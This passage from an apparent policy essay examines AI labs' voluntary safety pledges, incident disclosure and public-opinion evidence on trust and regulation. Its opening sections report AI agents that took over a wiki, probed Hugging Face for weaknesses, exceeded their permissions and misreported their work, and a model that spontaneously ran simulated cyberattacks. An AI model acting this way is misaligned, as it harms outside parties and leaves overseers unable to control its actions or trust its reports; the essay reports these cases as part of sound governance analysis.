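Anthropic's review is the best example of voluntary disclosure here, because the company looked for incidents and announced what it found. But it did so nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when journalists and officials had begun asking every lab the same question. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint that the company told Congress to blame the incidents on a misconfigured test rather than the model's goals, and later retreated from that position.

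OpenAI has the weakest record on timely disclosure. Researchers found about 17,000 posts by its agents on the German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher in Germany later traced hostile activity against Hugging Face back to 13 May. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the event of that date, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond what the company had described. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" and said it was ranking disclosures by severity, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI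 halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026).

All the cases in the table left traces on computers outside the labs, where a victim or a researcher might find them. Labs may be less forthcoming about a dangerous result that stays inside the lab, because it leaves no such traces.

### A cancelled release and a delayed training run

On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference was due to open, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions and for telling users accurately what it had done. It did worse on both than its predecessor. The Wall Street Journal called this a rare case of a major AI company cancelling a release over safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI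 Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026).

OpenAI gave up a launch in a fiercely competitive market, which is better evidence of commitment than any signed pledge. The decision also partly served the company's interests. Customers would not have wanted an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and another public incident that autumn could have been ruinous. Outsiders cannot test the unreleased model, so OpenAI's staff are the main source on what was wrong with it. A study published the same day by Britain's AI Security Institute gives their concern some independent support. In the study, the earlier GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks significantly more often than two older OpenAI models.

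Anthropic's delay is harder to judge. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It was also holding back the general release of new advanced models, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei called the delays costly and said no particular security or safety problem had prompted them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

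Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Claude Opus 5.5 had gone on sale in September, and two more models had followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The share price rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement. The post acknowledges that funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the pause.

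The best evidence that the delay was real is an earlier document, Anthropic's October filing for its share offering. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. It warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks heavy legal penalties, so the statement is more credible than the same claim in an essay. But the filing does not show how much the delay cost, or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway.

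Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. If so, that was a bigger sacrifice than the six-week delay, though only Anthropic knows how far ahead it was.

### Tests by a competitor

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and each published its findings in August. Each company relaxed some safeguards so that the other could examine how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did, while OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models attempted more of them and made more mistakes.

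Unlike some auditors a lab might hire, a competitor has the expertise to find faults and no wish to flatter. But two labs that test each other can be lenient, because each expects to be tested in turn. The exercise also carried fairly little risk for the companies, because they had already released the models and an embarrassing result could not delay a launch. Giving a rival access before release, with time to act on its findings, would have tested their commitment more.

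### How much credit belongs to coalitions

None of the published accounts of these episodes mentions a coalition fining, suspending or publicly criticising a member, though the Frontier Model Forum may have rebuked a company in private. Five days after Australia's prime minister publicly rebuked OpenAI, the company was still welcome at the White House, where it signed the accord with the other companies on 29 September. By the standard of the club theory, the apparent lack of sanctions is only a partial failure, because the Forum has so few enforceable rules that a lab can cause a serious incident without clearly breaking one.

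The good conduct is easier to connect to other causes. Anthropic published its incidents and OpenAI published its technical report before the accord existed. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum when they tested each other's models, but membership did not require this. When Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cited both the accord and the company's own promise from a month earlier. The accord may have strengthened the company's resolve, but METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year.

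Companies can also copy one another without a joint pledge. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei on one way this happens. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in it. His account is self-interested, but the pressure it describes would also apply to a lab outside any coalition.

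Legal exposure is a plausible cause at OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the same week that it published its technical report, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Its staff also mattered. Before the hack, executives had dismissed employees who wanted better monitoring, but in September its researchers' concerns were enough to stop a release. In between, OpenAI went through a public hack, state investigations and months of hostile press coverage, while no coalition gained any power over its releases. The company signed the accord the day after it confirmed the cancellation, so the negotiations may have influenced the decision, but it attributed the decision to the model's test results.

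## How voluntary measures change what people want from government

No one can test whether OpenAI would still have cancelled its release in the autumn of 2026 without the accord, but researchers can run experiments on public opinion. Suppose 2,000 adults take a survey, and a computer picks half of them at random to read about an industry's safety pledge while the rest read something unrelated. If 52 per cent of those who read about the pledge want a new law, against 60 per cent of the others, reading about the pledge lowered support by about 8 points. Because the groups were picked at random, they should differ only slightly in age, politics or anything else. An ordinary poll lacks this safeguard, because people who have heard of the accord may follow AI news closely and have held firm views on regulation long before anyone signed it.

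### Who should write the rules for AI

A conjoint experiment uses chance in the same way to study several features of a policy at once. Respondents choose between two proposals shown side by side. A computer sets each feature at random, so the proposals that companies would write are otherwise the same, on average, as those that governments would write. If respondents choose the government versions more often, the reason must be who writes them.

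Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

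Respondents slightly preferred government authority, choosing a proposal 2.9 percentage points less often when technology firms would write the rules. They chose a proposal 12.5 points more often when it aimed at safety instead of innovation. These averages include many pairs in which both proposals had the same rule-writer or the same aim. The figures imply that respondents chose the government version about 52 or 53 times in 100 when the rule-writers differed, and the safety version about 61 times in 100 when the aims differed.

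Respondents cared so much more about the purpose of the rules than about who wrote them that they preferred self-regulation for safety to government regulation for innovation. For national rules, the estimates imply that respondents would choose safety rules written by firms 53 per cent of the time and innovation rules written by a government 44 per cent of the time. A coalition that promises safety while the government talks mainly about innovation could therefore be quite popular. Even the least popular combination, national self-regulation to promote innovation, had an implied rating of about 4.5 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral.

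The pooled result hides large differences between countries. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often respondents chose a proposal.

| Country | Firms write the rules instead of government | The aim is safety instead of innovation |
|---|---|---|
| China | −10.5 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Germany | −5.7 | +21.0 |
| United Kingdom | −5.2 | +22.2 |
| United States | −2.8 | +16.8 |
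| India | −1.6 (not significant) | +3.0 (not significant) |
| Brazil | +2.6 | +9.3 |
| South Africa | +3.0 (not significant) | +14.2 |
| All seven | −2.9 | +12.5 |

Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. The South African estimate is a little higher but much less precise (plausible range about −0.6 to +6.5 points), so it does not establish a preference either way. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private rule-making where the state is less equipped to govern complex technology.

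Preferences also varied by topic. Respondents had no clear preference about who should write rules for the workplace, where the difference was 0.6 points, but they preferred government by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 points for warfare. Both are activities of the state, so these results may be a poor guide to who people think should test a commercial model's ability to hack.

Respondents also favoured government more after the first topic they saw. Government's advantage was 4.0 points larger on the second topic than on the first, and 2.9 points larger on the third than on the first. It averaged 2.9 points over all three, so it must have been only about 0.6 points on the first. Many people probably had no settled view of who should write the rules and formed one while answering.

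Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that strategies built on innovation, private self-regulation and national rules may meet greater public resistance. Their evidence is strong for innovation, but the effect for self-regulation is too small, and varies too much by country and topic, to support a confident forecast. But opposition may be firmer among influential people. Respondents with a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job preferred government authority by 8.6 points more than those with none of these advantages.

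### How a modest programme weakens demand for law

The respondents in that survey were choosing between possible rules and had no existing voluntary programme to consider. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested what happens when industry has already acted. In their experiments on environmental policy, modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter law. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

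Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, distinguishes a programme's depth (how much firms commit to do) from its breadth (how many of them take part). He reads the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues as evidence that even shallow commitments can reduce support for a law if firms across the industry take part. A broad, shallow programme is then the most efficient choice for companies that want to avoid regulation. The accord is close to this, since it has many members and few promises that outsiders can check.

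The effect on officials may matter most for AI. Only a small number of people draft AI laws, so a bill that most voters want could fail if a few of those people lose interest.

Swiss evidence suggests that the credibility of a voluntary promise matters. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) drew on a national referendum about how Swiss companies behave in other countries. In a representative survey experiment with 1,564 people, about 60 per cent supported state intervention when they had no information about voluntary action. Learning of corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially. This is compatible with the finding that modest programmes are enough, because voters may find a modest promise credible and consider it sufficient.

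Kolcava sets out the reasoning as a formula, R = R(P(L), M(L)). R is a citizen's demand for more regulation. It rises with P, how effective the citizen expects additional government policy to be, and falls with M, the perceived cost of getting firms to do more. Both P and M depend on L, how much firms already seem to be doing voluntarily. As L rises, R falls for two reasons. P falls because less of the problem is left for a law to solve, and M rises because further improvements look more expensive.

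None of these experiments concerned AI. The reasoning about costs and benefits should carry over, but the size of the effect may not. Swiss shoppers can see whether there is less plastic packaging, but hardly anyone can observe whether a lab has secured its model weights. People may therefore rely more on the names of the signatories, or on a president's endorsement, when they judge an AI pledge. Views on AI regulation also seem less settled, judging by how they drifted during Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, so a pledge or another hack might easily shift them.

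### Less demand for law without more trust

Credibility is part of L, so trust somewhat affects how a pledge works. But a pledge can lower demand for a law without changing anyone's trust in the companies.

Suppose a voter supports an AI law because she expects it to prevent harm worth 100 and to cost 85. The labs then sign a pledge that would prevent harm worth 50 if they kept it. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that they will, so she expects the pledge to prevent harm worth 20. That leaves 80 for the law to prevent, and because the law would still cost 85, she now opposes it. The labs have avoided a law she would have supported, even though she trusts their promises no more than she did a year earlier and thinks they will probably break this one.

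If support for regulation falls after companies sign a pledge, that is not evidence that people trust the companies, because the fall fits at least as well with the view that companies make pledges to forestall regulation. People who do come to trust them may still want binding rules, just as they want inspections of restaurants they like.

Survey results differ on how closely trust in companies is related to support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less supportive of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found almost no correlation (0.04) between trust in technology companies and agreement that AI requires regulation. The difference may be partly due to wording, because a person can trust technology companies in general and still doubt that they will develop AI safely. Neither comparison can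 show that a change in trust would change what people want from government.

Criticism can also lower people's opinion of companies' efforts without making them much more likely to want a law. Kolcava tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019, using real debates about plastic packaging and car emissions. Some respondents read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about an industry's voluntary efforts, such as supermarkets' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020. Another group read the same claims followed by an accusation of greenwashing, or exaggerating the companies' environmental record.

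The accusation made respondents think the voluntary measures were less effective and doubt more that environmental protection and company profits go together. But their support for government action changed only modestly. People on the political right were more likely to respond by supporting regulation, perhaps because the accusation contradicted more of what they had believed. Kolcava also suggests that many citizens already held firm policy views after years of public debate about plastic waste.

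If opinion on AI behaves the same way, bad compliance scores may damage a coalition's reputation without creating much pressure for a law. Campaigners would still have to organise that pressure, for example through petitions. The experiment may even overstate the effect of criticism, because respondents read the accusation immediately after the companies' claims. Outside a survey, people who saw a signing ceremony on the news may never hear about a failed audit a year later.

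### The safeguards that people want

Some forms of voluntary action appeal to people far more than others. *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports a conjoint experiment with 1,941 Swiss citizens on schemes that mix private and public control of either pesticides or investments that damage the climate. In every case the government had already set a target, and respondents chose between ways of reaching it. The table compares the least and most popular versions of each feature with the accord.

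| Feature | Least popular | Most popular | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on measures | Firms alone (chosen 32% of the time) | Firms, campaign groups and parliament (65%) | Each company, within a pledge signed at the White House |
| Who monitors firms' reports | Nobody (37%) | Government and campaign groups (60%) | An auditor that the company hires |
| Who sees the reports | Confidential | Public (13 points higher) | The board committee, with no promise to publish |
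| Binding rules if firms miss the target | Never | From 2025, the earliest date offered (18 points higher) | No target and no date |

The accord is close to the least popular version on most of these features. An outside auditor is better than no monitoring, but respondents did not judge one that companies choose themselves. The Paris call would probably be more popular, because it gives national authorities a role and plans a public repository of test results.

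The Swiss respondents wanted firms and the state to share control. They chose schemes designed by firms and parliament together 53 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for schemes designed by parliament alone. They would also accept some secrecy. Schemes with confidential reports could be among the most popular, provided government and campaign groups monitored the firms and binding rules would follow by 2025 if the firms failed. This is encouraging for AI because some test results are too dangerous to publish.

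In a separate experiment on the same people, some read that parliament had designed a policy itself, and others read that it had adopted a proposal from business and campaign groups. The share who held parliament responsible for the outcome was about 5 percentage points lower in the second group, whether the policy succeeded or failed. People may likewise blame a government slightly less if it lets labs write their own safeguards and those safeguards fail.

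People may like monitoring and legal deadlines because they doubt that companies would behave well without them, so support for a well-monitored scheme is not the same as trust in the companies. A coalition that adds an auditor could become more popular even if people trust its members no more than before.

### From a survey to a vote

Survey respondents face no consequences for a wrong answer, and some hardly read the question. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, about 39 per cent failed a demanding attention check, and respondents chose the proposal listed first 55.8 per cent of the time. Neither problem created the overall preferences, since proposals appeared in random order and attentive respondents had slightly stronger preferences than the full sample. But the advantage of being listed first was larger than the advantage of government over industry. A campaign or a party's endorsement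 could easily outweigh a preference that weak.

Switzerland is a good place to study hypothetical policies because its citizens regularly vote on real ones. In November 2020 they voted on a proposal for rules on companies' conduct abroad. A majority of voters supported it, but it failed because it did not win a majority of the cantons, as Kolcava and colleagues note. In a vote that close, a voluntary programme could affect the result without changing many minds.

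The experiments provide the least evidence about how long the effects last. Kolcava's respondents gave their opinions within minutes of reading about the companies, and Lundgren and Tallberg questioned people only once, seven months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. An effect that fades within a week could still help companies if legislators vote that week, but it would not be evidence of durable trust.

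### Testing an AI pledge directly

None of these researchers showed people a pledge, an audit or a coalition from the AI industry and then measured their trust in the companies. An experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) came closer by varying an AI company's safeguards. Members of the public and AI researchers imagined working, ten years from now, at a technology company whose most advanced model they believed to have subjective experience. Support for the project differed significantly between a version with safeguards, one without them and a control version. But respondents judged the project, not the company's honesty. They could also take the safeguards as given, whereas the public has to decide whether to believe a real lab's promise.

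A direct test would randomly assign people to read an unrelated article, the text of the accord, or the accord plus a report that an auditor had published its findings. Researchers would then ask, in random order, whether respondents want a binding law and how likely they think a named company is to keep a specific promise within a year. The second question measures trust, and researchers could compare the answers to it with what the company had done a year later. They could also offer respondents the chance to send a message to a legislator, to see who cares enough to act.

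To test durability, the researchers would interview the same people again after a month and after a year. Before the last interview, they would show a random half of each group news of a serious incident. They would need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support for a law. With three groups, and half the participants dropping out over the year, they would have to recruit about 9,600 people, fewer than Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. Detecting the same difference among only those who read about the incident would take twice as many.

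If the accord reduced support for a law but did not change respondents' opinion of the company, it would have helped the labs politically without earning trust. If the auditor's report improved that opinion, and the improvement lasted a year even among people who had read about the incident, supporters of coalitions would have evidence that outside checks can build lasting trust.

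## Whether public trust in AI companies has risen

Opinion polls are currently the best record of whether people have come to trust AI companies more. In the United States, trust was low before the first joint pledges of 2023, rose modestly by 2025 and then slipped. Interviews for several polls that appeared to measure reactions to the accord ended before the companies signed it.

### Questions repeated in the same words

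Small changes in wording can change people's answers, so a trend is reliable only if the pollster keeps the question fixed. The longest such series on AI and business comes from Gallup and Bentley University, who ask, "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (quoted in Fox News, 2023). They first asked this on 8–15 May 2023, two months before the White House pledges. Bentley-Gallup's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (2023) reports that 21 per cent of the 5,458 adults surveyed trusted businesses "a lot" or "some".

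In 2024, 77 per cent of respondents trusted businesses not much or not at all, so at most 23 per cent had some trust (PR Newswire, *Public Desire for Businesses to Speak Out Hits New Low*, 2024). Gallup (2025) interviewed 3,007 adults on 5–12 May 2025 and found that 31 per cent had some trust. The latest figure, in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), is 27 per cent.

| Gallup survey | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" | Main events since the previous survey |
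|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 21% | |
| 2024 | 23% at most | White House pledges and Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) |
| May 2025 | 31% | Seoul commitments (May 2024); Trump's deregulation order (January 2025) |
| 2026 | 27% | SB 53 (September 2025); New Delhi commitments (February 2026) |

With samples of this size, chance can move a result by about 2 points in either direction. The rise in the year after the White House pledges is small enough that it could be chance, but the 8-point rise the following year is large enough to distinguish from it. The latest fall is probably real too, if Gallup interviewed about as many people in 2026 as in 2025.

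The big rise in trust followed the Seoul summit but may not reflect it, because the survey question is about businesses in general. A respondent may have been thinking of a bank with a chatbot and never have heard of the summit. People were also getting used to the technology. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18 per cent in July 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2025. Familiarity cannot fully explain the changes in trust, however, because ChatGPT use kept growing while trust fell.

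Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30 to 20 per cent in a year. If Gallup again interviewed people in May, as it did in 2023 and 2025, the decline came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack.

Pew's own question on trust is closer to what the coalitions promise. Pew asked people how much confidence they have in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". In August 2024, 32 per cent had at least some confidence. In February 2026, 33 per cent did, in a survey of 5,119 adults with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Between the two surveys, most of the leading labs published safety frameworks and the Forum's members agreed to share warnings. The New Delhi commitments came out the week of the second survey, too late to have much effect on it.

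Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows large changes within each party, although the total is stable. The table gives the share of each party with not too much or no confidence, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Not too much or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
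| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |

Distrust of the companies fell among Republicans and rose by about the same amount among Democrats. Both groups were judging the same companies, so the labs' conduct probably doesn't explain the difference. Over the same period, the presidency changed hands and some of the labs' leaders became regular guests at the Trump White House. If trust in the labs depends partly on which party they seem close to, it may not be durable, because the pattern could reverse after the next change of president.

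In a third set of repeated questions, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans whether AI development was being led by people or organisations that represent their interests. Only 5 per cent said yes in both April 2025 and March 2026. The share who said no rose from 37 to 47 per cent, while the share who did not know enough to answer fell from 54 to 46 per cent. People who formed an opinion between the two surveys seem mostly to have decided that the developers did not represent their interests. The share who thought businesses were open enough about their use of AI was 13 per cent in the first survey and 12 per cent in the second.

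### Before and after the accord

Several polls came out within days of the signing on 29 September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the next day, reported that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent with none at all. *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*, an agency report on the poll carried by the Lebanese site Al-Ahed News, says the interviews took place from 24 to 27 September, so respondents could not have known that the accord existed.

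The gap is easier to miss in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported the results on 8 October, nine days after the signing, but the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor* reported that the interviews had ended on 28 September, the day before the signing.

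A Reuters/Ipsos poll that NDTV Profit covered in September and a CBS News poll, published on 18 September as *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), were also too early to measure any effect of the accord. The CBS poll found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Only Pew, in a November survey, asked people about technology companies' leaders after the accord. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports the main result, and *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, gives the details.

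| Poll | Interviews | Adults asked | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days in September | 1,277 (±3 points) | 73% say AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm to society | Before |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 (±3.5) | 24% have "a lot" of or "some" trust in AI companies' leaders | Before |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | Before |
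| Pew Research Center | 16–23 November | 1,754 (±2.6) | 33% have a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in tech company leaders | After |

The difference between Quinnipiac's 24 per cent and Pew's 33 per cent does not show that the accord raised trust by 9 points, because the two pollsters asked about different people. Pew's "technology company leaders" could include the head of a firm that makes phones or runs a shopping site. Pew also asked specifically about acting in the public's best interests and offered different answers, including "a fair amount", which may appeal to someone who would hesitate to say they had "some trust".

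Pew's figures of 33 per cent in February and 33 per cent in November do not show that trust held steady through the summer's hacks, because the questions differed. The February question was about companies' handling of AI, and the November one was about leaders in general.

Pew's November result is more useful for measuring where tech leaders stand. Only 4 per cent of adults had a great deal of confidence in them. Overall confidence in tech leaders was about as low as confidence in elected officials, which stood at 32 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the military, 71 per cent for the police and 52 per cent for journalists. Business leaders stood at 38 per cent, 5 points above tech leaders. Pew asked about the two groups in separate random halves of its sample, and the gap is slightly larger than chance would normally produce. Americans therefore seem to trust tech leaders a little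 less than other executives, even after six companies had promised the president that they would monitor themselves.

None of these polls included a question about the accord itself. Quinnipiac could look for a change most simply by repeating its September question. With another sample of about 1,200, the margin of error on the difference between the two polls would be roughly 5 points, so trust would have to rise from 24 to about 29 per cent before anyone could be confident that it had risen. Detecting a smaller effect would require larger samples or repeated interviews with the same people.

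### Other reasons for opinion to change

Even a clear rise or fall in trust would be hard to attribute to a coalition, because other events affect trust at the same time. Suppose a coalition's accord raised trust by 3 points and a lawsuit over a hack lowered it by 5. A poll would show a fall of 2 points, although the accord had worked. A useless pledge could equally appear to succeed if a popular product came out in the same month.

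Fear of job losses is one of the more likely influences on public trust. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73 per cent in 2025 to 79 per cent in 2026. It rose from 62 to 75 per cent among adults under 30, the group whose trust in businesses fell most. A CBS News poll, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), found in May that large majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI use in order to gain power and replace workers. External audits of whether a model can escape from its test environment would not address either concern.

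Opposition to new local data centres also rose, from 49 per cent in February and March to 61 per cent in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On the day of the signing, The National's *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter fears* (2026) described voters as increasingly uneasy, for reasons including jobs, cybersecurity incidents and the environmental impact of data centres. Trump had been calling such fears "a hoax" for several weeks.

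The labs also added to public alarm. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 69 per cent of Americans had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development, stronger oversight and better safety standards. A lab that warns the public about its own technology may seem more honest but also make people more worried about what it is building, and the poll cannot separate these effects.

Most Americans were already suspicious of AI before they heard about the hacks, and there is surprisingly little evidence that their views had changed sharply by the autumn. In March 2026, before the incidents became public, Quinnipiac found that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, 53 per cent did. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in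 September, its highest yet. The September figure alone has a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could easily be chance. Neither question measures trust in the labs, which may have fallen even if views of the technology did not.

### Distrust of government and support for rules

People who distrust AI companies do not necessarily trust anyone else to control them. In Pew's February survey, 67 per cent of Americans doubted the government's ability to regulate AI, while 59 per cent doubted companies' ability to develop it responsibly. A CBS News survey of 2,064 adults in May (margin of error 2.7 points) found that two-thirds did not expect government policy to ensure appropriate use of AI. When AP-NORC asked which party people trusted more on AI, 39 per cent said neither, 23 per cent said the Democrats and 21 per cent said the Republicans.

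Yet public demand for rules is high. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, most people wanted federal officials to have a major role in setting such standards. In June and July, Annenberg found that 68 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 65 per cent in the spring, but the rise was not statistically significant, even among the 1,241 people it interviewed both times. The interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face hack, so they would make a good baseline for measuring how the same people's views have changed since.

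People can think a government regulates badly and still want it to regulate more. The word "independent" may also explain some of the 86 per cent. Quinnipiac's question did not specify who would write the standards, so someone who trusts neither Congress nor OpenAI could have imagined a body of scientists. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), itself a campaign group, fits this reading. Americans' top choices to decide how advanced AI develops were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth.

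SAFA's founders could try to meet this demand by presenting SAFA as independent, but they would have to persuade people that an organisation set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic really is. Its standards would also be voluntary at first, whereas the respondents supported a requirement.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* used a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans to examine support for softer measures, such as slowing AI development, separately from support for outright bans on some kinds of advanced AI. People who trusted AI companies more tended to support regulation less, while those who trusted the government more or saw AI as riskier were more likely to support both kinds of measure. People who distrust both the labs and the government therefore have reason to want regulation but also to doubt that it would work.

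Differences between people may still be a poor way to predict what happens when their trust changes. Between 2024 and early 2026, Pew recorded falling confidence in the government and no change in confidence in companies. If the study's pattern held over time, support for regulation should have weakened slightly. Instead, Quinnipiac found that the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026. That question may partly measure dissatisfaction with the government, so the rise does not disprove the pattern. But the 2023 data are not enough to predict that a coalition that won people's trust would also reduce their demand for legislation. The causation could also run the other way, because people who dislike regulation on principle may be more willing to believe that companies can manage without it.

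### Outside the United States

British opinion looks much like American opinion. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2 October 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular.

Trust is higher in many other countries than in the United States. The public-relations firm Edelman asks people around the world whether they trust businesses in various sectors to do what is right. In its 2024 Trust Barometer, an average of 53 per cent trusted AI companies, down from 61 per cent five years earlier. In the United States, the figure had fallen from 50 to 35 per cent. Most of that decline must have come before the coalitions of 2023 could have made much difference, so the coalitions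 began when trust was already low. In 2025, Edelman found that 72 per cent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans.

The Chinese figure measures trust in the technology, and people may trust the companies behind it less. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (August 2026) reported that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI itself. The coalitions also deserve little credit for Chinese trust in AI, since Chinese developers have mostly stayed out of them. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government rules over industry rules. They may trust AI because they expect the state to keep the companies under control.

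## What membership has gained the labs with governments

Governments can show confidence in a company by consulting it on policy, letting it regulate itself, or giving it the benefit of the doubt in a dispute. American officials have consulted the labs frequently since 2023, under two presidents, and Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety. But several states have turned the labs' promises into legal duties, and coalition membership seems to have given the labs very little protection in disputes.

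### From the 2023 pledges to an executive order

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the pledges of July 2023, calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". On the day the first companies signed, President Biden's administration also announced that it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

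Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government. The order's text (Federal Register, 2023) follows the pledges closely. The companies had promised to pay particular attention to five dangers when testing their models: biological and similar weapons, hacking, the use of tools to affect other systems, self-replication, and harms to society such as bias. The order listed the first four in the same sequence and required developers to report their test results on them until official testing guidance was ready. Developers also had to report how they protected their model weights, the subject of another pledge.

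The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) says that the order "built on the voluntary commitments". The match in wording supports this but does not show that the companies' pledges caused the order. Officials were already planning the order when they announced the pledges, so the pledges may have been an early version of a policy the government had chosen anyway.

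The order made reporting compulsory, but no company had to pass a test or delay a model. It also depended on the president's continued support, because the promised legislation never came. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it (U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later, the White House accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control" in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025).

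Some effects of the Biden administration's AI policy outlasted the administration. The model-testing institute it had set up at the Commerce Department continued under a new name, CAISI. In SB 53, California's legislators used the same threshold as Biden's executive order to identify the most powerful models, 10^26 computing operations. The promises that companies had made to the administration also remained in place.

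### Influence over Trump's orders

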